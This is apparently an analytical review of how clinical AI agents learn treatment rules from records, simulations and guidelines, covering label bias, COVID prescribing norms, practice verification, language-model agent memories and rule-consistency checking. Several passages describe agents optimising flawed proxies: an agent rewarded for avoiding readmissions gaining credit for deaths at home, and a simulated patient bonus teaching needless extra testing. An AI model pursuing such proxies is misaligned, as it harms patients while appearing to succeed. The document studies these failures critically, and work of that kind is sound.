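Each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at and redraw. The model again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the project had not noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order it for people who look well. An agent could easily turn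 that pattern into a rule that skipping the test is safe.

Caruana argues that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem, because other findings, such as wheezing, could carry part of the same pattern, and nobody would see it there. He adds that the prediction is correct for some purposes. For example, an insurer who wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under the usual care should use it unchanged. So a reviewer can't judge a learned rule without knowing what the agent will do with it.

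### Most doctors can be wrong at once

An agent that learns rules from common practice also learns the mistakes in that practice. *Modeling Descriptive Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Derevitskii and Kovalchuk, 2026) used the records of 1,992 COVID-19 cases at a large medical centre, from May 2020 to March 2021, to rank 33 treatments by how strongly doctors tended to use them in successive periods. Late in the first wave, the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine ranked first. New editions of the national guidelines then warned that hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine had too little effect and could harm the heart. Both drugs fell in the ranking, as did azithromycin, an antibiotic that doctors had given alongside hydroxychloroquine, while dexamethasone, a steroid that the new editions recommended, rose.

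| Treatment | Rank late in the first wave | Rank after the new guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 1 | 28 |
| Azithromycin | 4 | 27 |
| Chloroquine | 8 | 29 |
| Dexamethasone | 19 | 4 |

These ranks don't show how many patients received each drug. But an agent trained on the first-wave records would almost certainly have learned that COVID-19 patients should get hydroxychloroquine. That rule would have described the hospital's practice correctly, but following it would have left patients worse off.

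It might also have been slow to change. In the earlier three-test example, each visit that fits a rule doubles the odds in its favour, and each exception divides them by three. If 40 patients in a row had received hydroxychloroquine, an agent with those settings would have to see 20 in a row who did not before its belief in the rule fell below the threshold of 0.95. Anyone who read the new guideline could have withdrawn the rule the same day.

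Doctors at the same centre later moved away from the guidelines. After the Alpha variant appeared, the steroid prednisolone rose from 26th to 10th. Enoxaparin, a blood thinner that the guidelines required alongside steroids, fell from 16th to 25th. Li and colleagues interpret this as doctors adapting to a changed disease. They may be right, but prescription counts don't measure whether the patients did better.

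Departures from guidelines are also common outside emergencies. Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024), in *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, had nurses check the records of 294 residents in 25 homes against 236 indicators drawn from guidelines. Care met the indicators 53.2% of the time, ranging from 81.3% for bladder and bowel care to 12.2% for depression. The depression figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 36.8%). All the homes were in South Australia and none was privately run, so the average may not hold elsewhere.

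Practice can fall further behind as guidelines change. *Nonadherence to changing guidelines in early breast cancer over two decades* covers drug treatment given in addition to surgery. Between 1992–1996 and 2007–2011, the share of patients for whom guidelines recommended such treatment rose from 43.8% to 98.9%, while the share treated as the guidelines advised fell from 82.2% to 70.1%. In 2007–2011, 28.2% of patients got too little treatment and 1.7% got too much, so the errors an agent learned from their care would mostly be undertreatment.

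Rules with several parts are especially easy to mislearn. *Effectiveness of dissemination strategies of maternal clinical guidelines* reports a study from Uganda of three steps that help prevent heavy bleeding after childbirth. Staff gave a drug to contract the womb within a minute of the birth in 68.2% of cases, delivered the placenta by controlled pulling on the cord in 77.3%, and delayed clamping the cord in 61.7%. They did all three in only 34%, about the share expected if they missed each step independently (0.682 × 0.773 × 0.617 = 0.33). An agent could conclude that each step is usual but that the full set is not required, as it could with the three tests in Rostov.

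*Adherence to strong recommendations of the German Polytrauma Guideline* notes that a patient's condition or preferences can justify departing from a recommendation, although it still classes adherence below 80% as poor.

Accepted practices, and even guidelines, are sometimes wrong. A medical reversal occurs when a randomized trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser one. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials. Only 1,644 of those trials tested established practices, so about one in four of the relevant trials ended in a reversal. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, or about one in eight. Neither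 rate is the share of all medical practices that are wrong, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt.

One of the reversals concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots in the legs. In the trial, 10% of patients who wore the stockings developed clots, as did 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. A learned rule to fit the stockings would have matched both common practice and the guidelines.

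### A recorded outcome can misrepresent health

An agent that learned from patients' outcomes instead of doctors' habits would avoid copying some of these mistakes, but it would depend on how the hospital records outcomes. The recorded outcome a program learns to predict is called its label. Label bias arises when the label differs systematically from what matters to patients.

In the pneumonia data, Cooper and colleagues counted a patient as alive if the hospital had discharged or transferred them, or if they were still alive in hospital after 60 days. A patient who died the day after a transfer to another hospital therefore counted as a survivor. This definition matters most for the patients whom a model rates as safest. At the most cautious setting, most of the models picked out about 435 of the 4,352 test patients as likely survivors, and no more than two of the 435 were recorded as having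 died. If two more had died after a transfer, the true error rate would have been at least double the recorded one.

Caruana and colleagues also used a later dataset of almost 300,000 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Readmission is a common measure of quality, and hospitals with unusually high rates face financial penalties. This label is more troubling because someone who dies at home is never readmitted. An agent rewarded for preventing readmissions would get the same credit for that death as for a full recovery.

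The effect of age in two models may be an example of this. Being 86 raises the odds of death by about 42% in the pneumonia model, while being 90 or over raises the odds of return by only about 3% in the readmission model. Caruana and colleagues give several reasons for the difference, including that some very old patients die at home. The data do not show how much of the difference these deaths explain.

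Other entries in a record can also be misleading. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate recorded as zero, because the database coded both normal and missing values that way. An agent could not use these data to learn when doctors think a heart rate is worth measuring.

### One agent can repeat a mistake on every patient

A doctor who follows a wrong rule affects only their own patients, and can be compared with colleagues who work differently. If one agent orders the tests for a whole clinic, its mistake affects every patient, and there are no colleagues working differently to compare it with. In *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, Ahn (2026) warns that an agent connected to a faulty clinical tool can quickly multiply errors, and that because agents act autonomously, a mistake can spread through later steps.

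Using several agents gives limited protection if they all learned from the same records. Cooper and colleagues had five of their models each predict survival for about 60% of the test patients. At least one model predicted survival for 144 patients who died, and all five did so for 33 of them. If the models' errors had been independent, all five would almost never have been wrong about the same patient. These 33 patients presumably looked well on the recorded findings, and a sixth model using the same findings might well have made the same error.

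The agent's own actions also become evidence for later agents. Suppose an agent orders the tests at half of the visits to the Rostov clinic and always stops after two, while the doctors complete all three at 80% of their own visits. The records would then show the full set at 40% of visits, the same rate the earlier example assumed for a clinic without the rule, so the next agent to learn from them would conclude that no rule exists. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, learners picked up pointless bans from one another in a similar way. A clinic could reduce the risk by recording who or what decided on each order and leaving the agent's orders out of later training, although this would not remove the influence of doctors who had started to copy the agent.

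Human rules already feed back into medical data in this way. Doctors treated asthma as dangerous, and they did so successfully enough that it looked protective in the records. If a hospital had then sent its asthmatic patients home, an inpatient database like Cooper's would not have included any deaths at home.

### The worst outcomes are rare

A learner needs many examples to notice a rare harm, and clinics are often small. Suppose leaving out a test leads to one serious injury in 500 patients. The least busy neurologist in the Rostov records saw roughly 170 patients over five years. The chance of seeing no such injury among that many patients is about 71%, so an agent could watch for all five years and find no sign that the test matters.

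Much larger datasets can also be too small. Cooper and colleagues had 4,352 test patients, but the models' error rates were too close to tell reliably which model was safest. They calculated that a reliable comparison with logistic regression would need between 27,419 and about 2.6 million cases, depending on the model and on how many patients it judged safe. No single clinic could gather that many pneumonia patients. For rare harms, a reviewer often has to rely on medical knowledge of why a rule might be dangerous, as the doctors did with asthma.

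### How often AI advice is harmful

There are still few direct measurements of harm from medical agents, and many come from invented cases. Ahn describes a test by Ferber and colleagues of an agent that advised on 20 fictional patients with cancers of the digestive system. Assessors divided its answers into 245 statements and judged 223 (91%) correct and six (2.4%) potentially harmful. The rate per statement was low, but the advice for each patient contained about 12 statements on average. If the six potentially harmful statements were about six different patients, 30% of the patients would have received one.

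Omissions are harder to count, because an assessor must first decide what the answer should have contained. In the same test, the agent covered 87.2% of the expected points, while the language model GPT-4 alone covered 30.3%. The agent still left out about one point in eight, and the score does not show how many of those omissions would have hurt anyone. Ahn argues that tests of agents should measure harmful omissions as well as final answers. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly warn that a fluent answer can leave out a critical alternative. A clinician may not notice the gap, especially since people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

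GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may do much better. How an agent is built also makes a large difference. Ahn reports a study by Goodell and colleagues in which agents performed clinical calculations, such as risk scores. Giving them task-specific calculators reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models, and from 88% to 16% for those based on Meta's LLaMA. But a calculator can only ensure that an agent applies a formula correctly. If the agent has learned to use the wrong formula, or to use the right one on the wrong patients, its answer will be precise but still bad for the patient.

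### Rejecting a good rule also has a cost

Rejecting every learned rule could also harm patients. If a rule correctly identifies patients who can go home, rejecting it keeps them in the hospital, where they may catch an infection. The pneumonia project's decision not to use its most accurate network may have caused similar harm, since a less accurate model will probably misjudge more patients.

Similar data also produced a rule that doctors could use. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) uses data on 14,199 inpatients, almost certainly the same ones, to sort patients into five classes by their risk of dying within 30 days. The researchers then tested the rule on 38,039 other inpatients and on another 2,287 patients, including some treated outside hospital, a group missing from the original data. The rule, known as the Pneumonia Severity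 Index, is now in common use. This suggests that flawed records can still yield a useful rule if someone checks it against patients whom those records left out.

Clinicians' own unwritten rules rarely go through such a check. In every reversal that Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted, doctors had adopted a practice before a trial showed it was no better than the alternative. It would be unfair to compare a learned rule with perfect care, because the care patients actually receive may follow guidelines only about half the time, as in the South Australian homes.

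How strong the evidence for a rule must be should depend on what the agent will do with the rule. If staff often forget a quick, harmless check, such as assessing a new resident's risk of skin wounds, an agent that adds it can do good even if the check is sometimes unnecessary. A rule for cancelling a test or sending a patient home needs much stronger evidence, because the good outcomes in the records may have depended on the care that the rule would stop.

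## Checking a rule by acting on it: practice verification

In practice verification, agents act on a learned rule in some environment and then adjust their belief in it according to how well it worked. Such a trial can show how patients would fare if an agent followed a new rule, which old records can't. Li and colleagues added this check to the Bayesian rule induction they had adopted from Oldenburg and Tan, and used it in their simulated vertigo clinic. They tried the rules only in simulation, which spares real patients but means the agents can discover only what the designers programmed.

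### Two explanations for bad rules

Li and colleagues suggest two reasons why rule induction can leave agents believing in nonfunctional rules, which serve no purpose. The first is chance: because the method is probabilistic, agents can come to partly believe in a rule that hardly anybody follows. Such rules are rare in real life, the researchers argue, usually because something outside the group suppresses them. The second is mutual reinforcement, in which a few agents adopt a rule, see one another following it, and take this as further evidence for it, much as people in an online echo chamber do. Different groups can then settle on different rules, so the agents as a whole never agree on a single set.

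The second explanation seems more important, given how Oldenburg and Tan's agents picked up pointless bans from one another. Practice can stop agents from reinforcing these bans if the environment responds the same way whatever the agents believe. An agent that refuses to walk east collects fewer apples however many others share its belief. In a hospital, though, part of the response comes from colleagues. If they have learned the same pointless rule, they will approve of an agent that follows it.

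### The formulas

In the simulated clinic, each action *a* that leads from state *s* to state *s′* earns a reward:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *C*(*a*) + Σ [*C*(*n*) + *r*(*n*)] · *N*ₙ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), summed over the candidate rules *n*

*C*(*a*) is the medical cost of the action, such as the cost of a test. *C*(*n*) is the cost of complying with rule *n*, and *r*(*n*) is the reward for doing so. As before, *N*ₙ is 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise.

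The formula does not penalize breaking a rule, because the bracketed term becomes zero when *N*ₙ is 0, but the experiment does impose penalties. The mismatch probably comes from Oldenburg and Tan's reward formula, which has a similar form but uses 1 for a violation, so that the penalty applies to those who break the rule. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to add the penalties separately.

The agents watch one another and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. At intervals they also practise the rules they believe in, and then adjust the belief *b*(*n*) in each rule in two steps:

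*b′*(*n*) = *α* · *b*(*n*)

*b″*(*n*) = *b′*(*n*) / Σ *b′*(*k*), summed over all the candidate rules *k*

The regulation factor *α* lies between 0 and 1 and is supposed to reflect how well the rule worked. The second step, normalisation, rescales the beliefs so that they add up to 1. Li and colleagues write that an "external validation process" determines *α*, but they do not explain how this process measures success or converts the measurement into a value of *α*.

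Two further mechanisms, both borrowed from the training of neural networks, smooth the changes in belief. They use a quantity *g*, the gradient, which represents the direction and size of the change that the latest evidence calls for:

momentum: *m*(new) = 0.9 · *m*(old) + 0.1 · *g*

variability: *v*(new) = 0.999 · *v*(old) + 0.001 · *g*²

learning rate = 0.001 / √(*v* + *ε*)

Momentum averages recent changes, so one odd observation cannot change a belief much. The adaptive learning rate shrinks the steps when a rule's gradients have been large, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Li and colleagues wanted to keep beliefs from jumping suddenly or getting stuck on a poor set of rules. They do not define the function whose gradient is *g* or give the final step that combines the momentum with the learning rate, so it is hard to work out how the smoothing interacts with practice.

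Both mechanisms work on evidence the agent already has, so neither is an external check. The agent can learn a wrong rule from a smooth curve as easily as from a jagged one. Smoothing might even be a disadvantage in a real clinic, because a single grave injury would at first count for only a tenth of its full weight.

### What the adjustment can and cannot do

The published formula does not label *α* by rule. If *α* is the same for every rule, it has no effect. Take three rules with beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying each by 0.7 gives 0.42, 0.21 and 0.07, which add up to 0.70. Dividing each by 0.70 restores the original beliefs.

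The check works only if *α* differs between rules. Li and colleagues probably intended this, since they describe adjusting each belief by that rule's success. Suppose the first rule works and keeps an *α* of 1, while the other two fail and get 0.7. The products are 0.6, 0.21 and 0.07, and after normalisation the beliefs are about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. One round changes little, but if the results stay the same for 25 rounds, the ratio of a failing rule's belief to the successful rule's falls to 0.7²⁵, or about 0.0001, of its initial value.

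Normalisation still causes two problems. If all three rules fail, the program multiplies each belief by 0.7, and normalising then returns them to their previous values. Practice can therefore rank the candidates but cannot reject the whole list, even if every rule on it is wrong. The second problem is that several rules can be in force at once, but no two beliefs can both rise above 0.5 if they must all sum to 1.

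A simple remedy would be to multiply the odds of each rule by *α* separately. The belief in a failing rule would then drop from 0.3 to 0.23, whatever happened to the other rules.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues gave the agents two protocols to find, the three-test rule and one that required chief and assistant doctors to attend a teaching activity every 31 time steps. For each run, the researchers added six control rules, drawn at random from a list of 30 that combined doctors' roles, tests and time steps. One control rule required chief doctors to use the saccade test, a check of rapid eye movements, on even time steps.

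An agent lost 0.1 for each test it used. It gained 1 for complying with either protocol, lost 3 for breaking the three-test rule, and lost 1 for missing the teaching. Agents that used more tests also had a 50% chance of a 0.5 bonus from simulated patients. The agents drew a new set of rules to obey every 15 steps and practised their rules every 100 steps, with *α* set to 0.7.

In the first run, two chief doctors and eight assistants interacted for 2,500 steps and learned the three-test rule within about 1,500. Li and colleagues then extended the run to 5,000 steps, though they describe it as having 20 agents instead of ten. The table gives the average beliefs they report for the longer run, along with the same averages rescaled to add up to 1.

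| Rule | Reported belief | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Use all three tests (protocol) | 0.8667 | 0.32 |
| Attend teaching (protocol) | 0.8023 | 0.30 |
| Use the Babinski–Weil test if not used recently | 0.2989 | 0.11 |
| Use the Romberg test if not used recently | 0.2450 | 0.09 |
| Use the head-shake test every 10 steps | 0.2274 | 0.08 |
| Use the step test if not used last time | 0.1138 | 0.04 |
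| Use the Halmagyi test every 20 steps | 0.1046 | 0.04 |
| Use the saccade test on even steps | 0.0320 | 0.01 |

Belief in the protocols ended much higher than belief in the control rules. However, the reported beliefs add up to 2.69, so the program cannot have normalised them as the formula prescribes. It may have compared each rule only with its own negation, which would avoid the problems of a shared total. Even on the reported figures, neither protocol reached the 0.95 at which Oldenburg and Tan's agents accept a rule, so an agent using that threshold would still not follow the three-test rule after 5,000 steps.

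Belief in some control rules also ended higher than expected. The 5,000 steps allow 50 rounds of practice, and 50 failures with an *α* of 0.7 would cut a rule's relative weight to about 0.00000002 of its starting value. Yet belief in the Babinski–Weil rule, about a test in which the patient walks back and forth with eyes closed, ended at 0.30. The rule may not have failed every time, or the agents may have rebuilt their belief between rounds by watching one another obey it. In the second case, the check did not fully remove the echo chamber.

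In the longer run, one agent's belief in the teaching rule rose slightly but suddenly after the agent completely violated it. Li and colleagues link the rise to practice, which makes sense if the agent was penalized and learned from it. But the agent's belief in two control rules rose at the same time, and missing a teaching session is no evidence for either, so the episode is hard to interpret. The agent's belief in the teaching rule was not clearly different from its belief in the control rules until about step 2,000.

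### The simulation already contained the answer

The rewards favoured the two protocols from the start. A doctor who used exactly the three tests earned 1 and lost 0.3 for the tests, a net reward of 0.7. A doctor who stopped after two tests lost 0.2 for the tests and 3 as a penalty, a net loss of 3.2. Li and colleagues set the temperature in the Boltzmann formula to 5. Based only on immediate rewards, and excluding the patients' bonus, an agent would be exp(3.9/5) or about 2.2 times as likely to complete the set as to stop at two. For the teaching rule, the gap between obeying and disobeying is 2, so an agent would be about 1.5 times as likely to obey. The experiment's description lists no reward or penalty for the control rules. The agents' final beliefs follow the same order as these differences in reward.

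So the agents learned which behaviour their designers had chosen to reward, but not whether the three tests help patients. This is at most a check of fidelity. It also has limited practical use, because the designers had to know the protocols before they could set the rewards, and a clinic that knows a rule well enough to penalise breaking it can give the agent the rule directly.

A more informative simulation would reward correct diagnoses. An agent that stopped after two tests would then lose points only when it missed a diagnosis, and the agents might find that the stepping test adds little. But the designers would need to model realistically how patients with each disorder respond to each test, which is much harder than listing penalties.

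The patients' bonus shows how an agent can learn bad medicine from a simulation. Li and colleagues do not specify how the chance of a bonus depends on the number of tests. If one extra test is enough to earn a 50% chance of a 0.5 bonus, the expected gain is 0.25 for a cost of 0.1. An agent would then learn that testing patients more than they need is worthwhile, and practice in the simulation would confirm it.

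The choice of control rules also made the task easier. No clinician would think that the need for a test depends on whether the time step is even. None of the 30 control rules resembles the plausible wrong rules that a real agent is likely to learn, such as that two tests are enough or that every dizzy patient needs a scan.

Some of the control rules are correct. For example, a doctor who always uses the three tests also obeys the rule to use the Romberg test if it has not been used recently, so a consistent learner would believe that rule at least as firmly as the protocol itself. These agents gave it 0.25, less than they gave the Babinski–Weil rule, although the protocol does not require the Babinski–Weil test.

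Li and colleagues do not report a run without practice verification. Their agents differ from Oldenburg and Tan's in the check, the smoothing, the rewards and the number of candidate rules (8 instead of 68), so the comparison cannot show which of these differences kept belief in the control rules low. A run with the same rewards and smoothing but no practice would have shown whether practice verification was responsible.

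The experiment shows that one learner can combine observation with practice, and that agents can separate two rewarded rules from six arbitrary ones when obeying a rule brings a quick reward. Practice might therefore help to catch rules whose drawbacks are obvious at once, such as one requiring a needless fourth test that takes up the doctor's time. It would be unlikely to reveal rare harms. If a rule injures one patient in 500, 50 rounds of practice with one patient each have only about a 10% chance of producing an injury. Injuring a real patient would also be an unacceptable way to discover that a rule is harmful.

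### Taking the guidance away

Li and colleagues want agents that need no external regulation, and they suggest working towards this by studying the mathematics of the agents' internal probabilities. In a later paper, *Cross-Scale Modeling of Healthcare Norms and Patient Features Dynamics*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for links between treatment norms and patients' characteristics in tuberculosis records, but they still relied on clinical expertise to decide which links mattered. Their clustering program set aside 7,980 of 20,872 records as noise. They describe these as specific cases outside their current focus, but a learned rule is most likely to be wrong for unusual patients.

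In their 2026 study of COVID-19 treatment, the source of the hydroxychloroquine data, Li and colleagues dropped Bayesian induction. They placed simulated doctors along a line that represents how inclined they are to use a given drug. If *P* is the number of doctors at point *x* at time *t*, it changes as follows:

∂*P*/∂*t* = *d*∇²*P* − ∇·[*P*(*cG* − ∇*V*)]

The first term on the right is random drift, and *d* sets its speed. The second is deliberate movement, where *G* compares the popularity of opinions on either side of a doctor and *c* sets how strongly the doctor moves towards the more popular side or, in some settings, away from it. *V* is an optional outside pull towards a fixed position on the line.

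The study then used the Wasserstein distance to compare what the simulated doctors considered normal practice with the recorded practice. This distance is roughly how far, on average, the points in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

| Drug and period | What guided the simulated doctors | Distance from recorded practice |
|---|---|---|
| Azithromycin, after new guidelines | Recorded practice as a target | 0.30 |
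| Prednisolone, before the Alpha variant | Recorded practice as a target | 0.31 |
| Prednisolone, after the Alpha variant | A weaker outside pull | 3.42 |
| Prednisolone, after the Alpha variant | Nothing | 8.94 |

The azithromycin figure is not comparable with the other two figures in the first, third and fourth rows, so these rows do not show that accuracy falls steadily as guidance weakens. It concerns a different drug, and its target was built into the fit. Li and colleagues used the target to represent the influence of the new guidelines, but took it from the practice recorded after those guidelines came out. The program then repeatedly adjusted how the agents perceived their peers to bring the agents closer to the target. Because the procedure was designed to make the distance small, a small distance is little evidence that the agents could have found the norm themselves. Using the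 earlier prednisolone figure instead removes the difference in drug, but that figure has the same built-in target and refers to another period.

The last two rows make a fairer comparison because they differ only in the outside pull. Without it, the doctors split into three groups and ended up much further from the records. Even with the pull, the match was poor. Li and colleagues scaled the recorded tendencies to lie between 0 and 1, so an average distance of 3.42 implies that some simulated norms lay well outside the range of anything a real doctor could do. They call the accuracy neutral, but they judge their distances against a line 40 units wide.

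All four figures also measure distance from what doctors did, so a perfect match to the first-wave records would have reproduced the use of hydroxychloroquine. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no current model, including theirs, lets agents induce norms through fully autonomous interaction.

### Lessons that language models test before keeping

Agents built on large language models can run a similar check on lessons written in ordinary sentences. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated hospital in which language models play all the patients, nurses and doctors. When a doctor agent gets a case wrong, it compares its decision with the correct one, writes a rule to avoid the mistake, and treats the same patient again. It keeps the rule if the second attempt succeeds and discards it otherwise. It also stores the cases it got right and consults them when it treats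 similar patients.

The simulator sets the correct answer by choosing a disease, and a language model then uses a medical knowledge base to invent a patient who fits it. In one example, the knowledge base links shingles to people over 50, so the model makes the patient 55. The doctor agent then retrieves a stored rule that people over 50 are likely to get shingles. The rule is reasonable, but it repeats an assumption used to create the patient, much as the agents in the vertigo clinic recovered the rewards their designers had set.

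A second attempt on the same patient is also a weak test of a rule. Suppose the agent misses a case of shingles and writes a rule that any 55-year-old with a rash has shingles. The rule would pass because this patient does have shingles, but it would then mislead the agent about a 55-year-old whose rash is eczema.

With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, reported accuracy in diagnosing rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%, although this reflects the stored cases as well as the rules. Li, Lai and colleagues also tested their agents on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With GPT-4o, the agents did better than other medical-agent methods of the time. The questions come from outside the simulator, which makes this an external check. But it tests the agent's whole memory at once, so a few bad rules could easily go unnoticed among many useful ones.

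Some later systems require evidence from more than one case. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes an agent that adds a rule only when lessons from at least two separate clinic visits support it. This keeps out rules based on a single unusual patient, but two visits to one clinic may reflect the same local habit. *Learning a Rule Bank to Revise 3D CT Reports with Independent Evidence* (2026) describes a system that uses outcomes across many cases to learn rules for correcting CT reports. The researchers also evaluate how the rules affect the detection of abnormalities. This is a better test than retrying the case that prompted the rule.

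The survival-prediction agent in *SAGEAgent* comes closest to practice verification. It scores each rule like this:

effectiveness = followed cases with a good outcome / all cases in which the agent followed the rule

The score measures how often cases turn out well when the agent follows the rule, but it doesn't compare this with what happens when the agent breaks it. Suppose an agent follows a rule in 200 cases and 180 turn out well, for a score of 0.90. If it breaks the rule in 200 similar cases and 196 turn out well, the rule is probably doing harm despite its high score. The agent records when it breaks a rule, so its designers could make this comparison. They would still need to check that the two groups of patients were alike, because a rule that the agent follows mainly for healthier patients will look good whatever it recommends.

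*MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) uses simulated outpatient visits to test how well stored lessons carry over to new patients. After each visit, a program scores the doctor agent and can write short lessons about what to do or avoid. The agent sees up to three relevant lessons before later decisions. Without memory, it made a fully correct diagnosis in 9.2% of 500 cases, compared with 34.2% on its third pass through the same cases with memory on.

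On 200 new cases, the improvement was much smaller, from 26.0% without memory to 29.5% with it, or seven more patients. This difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing seven measures. The only two significant improvements were a reduction of about 0.9 turns per visit and a 0.048 rise in overall "utility", a score that combines the quality of the result with the effort spent. About 0.018 of that rise came directly from the shorter visits. Much of the agent's gain on the repeated cases was therefore probably specific to those cases, which is why a rule should be tested on patients who were not involved in producing it.

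Zhang had two physicians independently score 80 outputs. They agreed closely on which diagnoses were correct, and in 21 of 24 group comparisons both agreed with the automatic scorer about which group did better. This agreement makes the scoring more credible, but the patients were simulated, and Zhang states that the scores are not evidence for deployment. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) makes the same point about medical simulations in general.

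Agents have also improved in other simulations. In *OpenHospital* (2026), doctor agents that reflected on their cases raised their diagnostic accuracy from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of training. It is harder to show that the stored lessons cause such gains. *MediSkill-Evo* compares agents with several kinds of memory, each holding about 250 items, but cautions that a single run of each cannot establish that a memory is necessary or beneficial.

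A program that summarises or merges lessons may also change their meaning. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), which concerns general-purpose agents, describes a memory that stores each piece of tested advice word for word. The program raises or lowers the confidence level assigned to the advice after each use, and deletes low-confidence entries when the memory is full. It freezes the memory during the final evaluation, so the result applies to a fixed set of lessons. Zhang's agent, by contrast, kept adding lessons while it worked through the 200 new cases.

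Some checks on a stored rule do not test whether it is right. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), a local agent can consult a remote specialist model and store the answer as a rule. Before the agent reuses the rule, a language model confirms that it applies to the new case, but a rule can apply to a case and still be wrong. VIBEMed, the self-modifying system in KeAi's announcement, has a "safety sandbox" that restricts model updates and access to data. The sandbox may limit the damage from a bad rule, but it does not identify the rule as bad.

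Designers can also write the rules down first and check the agent against them. *A Self-Evolving LLM Agent Framework for Role-Based Norm Compliance in Healthcare* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated doctors, nurses and other staff if-then rules, each with a severity from 1 to 5. After every episode, the program identifies the rules an agent broke and revises that agent's instructions. In simulated emergency triage, this reduced the violation rate from 0.29 to 0.13, whereas simply adding the rules to the agent's instructions raised it to 0.47.

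Fewer violations did not always mean less risk. In medication reviews, the full system had a lower violation rate than a simpler version that only reflected on its recent mistakes (0.27 against 0.36). But its severity-weighted risk was slightly higher (6.00 against 5.78), so it may have made fewer but more serious errors. Automatic judges produced these scores, and one trained person audited a sample. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules and severity ratings reflect modelling choices and are not clinically complete. An agent that followed every rule could still harm a patient in a situation the rules do not cover.

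## Checking a rule against guidelines and by logic

A simulated clinic can only confirm what its designers built into it. A guideline is a more independent standard, because it is based mainly on trials and other evidence from outside the simulation. A program can compare a learned rule with a guideline in seconds, but someone must first rewrite the guideline in a form the program can test. Once a set of rules is in that form, a program can also check its logic for faults without patient data.

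### Turning a guideline into something a program can test

Guideline authors write for doctors, who fill in whatever the text leaves out. A program needs an explicit statement of which patients a recommendation covers, what to do, when not to do it and how long it may take. Take the advice in *Posterior Circulation Stroke in Patients With Dizziness* on when to use the Hallpike test. A testable version might read:

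- Condition: changes of position bring on the dizziness, and the eyes are steady at rest.
- Action: perform the Hallpike test.
- Exception: the patient has an unstable neck.
- Time limit: before the end of the visit.

The advice gives only the condition and the action. The exception comes from what the London physiotherapists did, and the time limit is a guess, so a clinician would have to confirm both.

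The condition must also match something in the patient's record. A doctor may write "spins when she rolls over in bed", which the program must recognise as dizziness brought on by a change of position. Xu and colleagues report that agents still have difficulty turning a clinical request into a precise database query, and that coding errors can select the wrong patients. One system they describe, TrustEHRAgent, estimates its own confidence and gives no answer when that confidence is low. Giving no answer would be a sensible default here, because a record with no entry about the neck does not show that the neck is sound.

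Time limits need particular care. Bäumler, Balser and colleagues (2006), in *Verification of Medical Guidelines by Model Checking*, worked with an American guideline on jaundice in newborns. Jaundice comes from a build-up of bilirubin, a yellow pigment that can damage a baby's nervous system at high levels, and light therapy brings the level down. The researchers rewrote the ten pages of text, tables and flowchart as about 40 nested plans in Asbru, a language designed for medical plans. One of their conditions reads:

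(TSB-decrease = yes in [[4h, –], [–, 6h], [–, –]] SELF)

TSB is the total bilirubin in the blood, and SELF is the moment the plan starts. The first inner pair of brackets limits when an interval may begin, the second when it may end, and the third how long it may last. A dash means no limit. The condition is true if bilirubin stays below its starting level for at least one interval between four and six hours after treatment begins. The interval can be a single moment, so one lower reading at five hours is enough, even if the level has risen again by six. A doctor who wrote that bilirubin "should fall within four to six hours" may have meant something stricter, so the translator has to ask the doctor what was meant.

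### Contradictions, gaps and repeated rules

Programmers faced the problem of faulty medical rules long before agents began to learn them. ONCOCIN was a Stanford program that advised doctors on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment protocols. Its builders wrote the rules by hand with the help of cancer specialists. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that searched those rules for four faults:

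- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other always applies whenever it does.
- Missing rule: a situation calls for a decision, but no rule provides one.

The checker collects all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, lists every combination of their conditions, and works out which rules apply to each. The paper's example is the dose of Cytoxan, a cancer drug, in a particular drug combination. Three conditions with two values each give 2³ = 8 situations.

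| Blood counts allow the full dose | First chemotherapy cycle | First cycle since major radiation | Rule used | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | No fault |
| No | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 (default) | No fault |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82 | No fault |
| No | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | 76 (default) | No fault |
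| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rules 69 and 600 conflict in a situation where the patient needs a lower dose because of their blood counts. Rule 69 reduces the dose but rule 600 doesn't, so the conflict could have harmed a patient.

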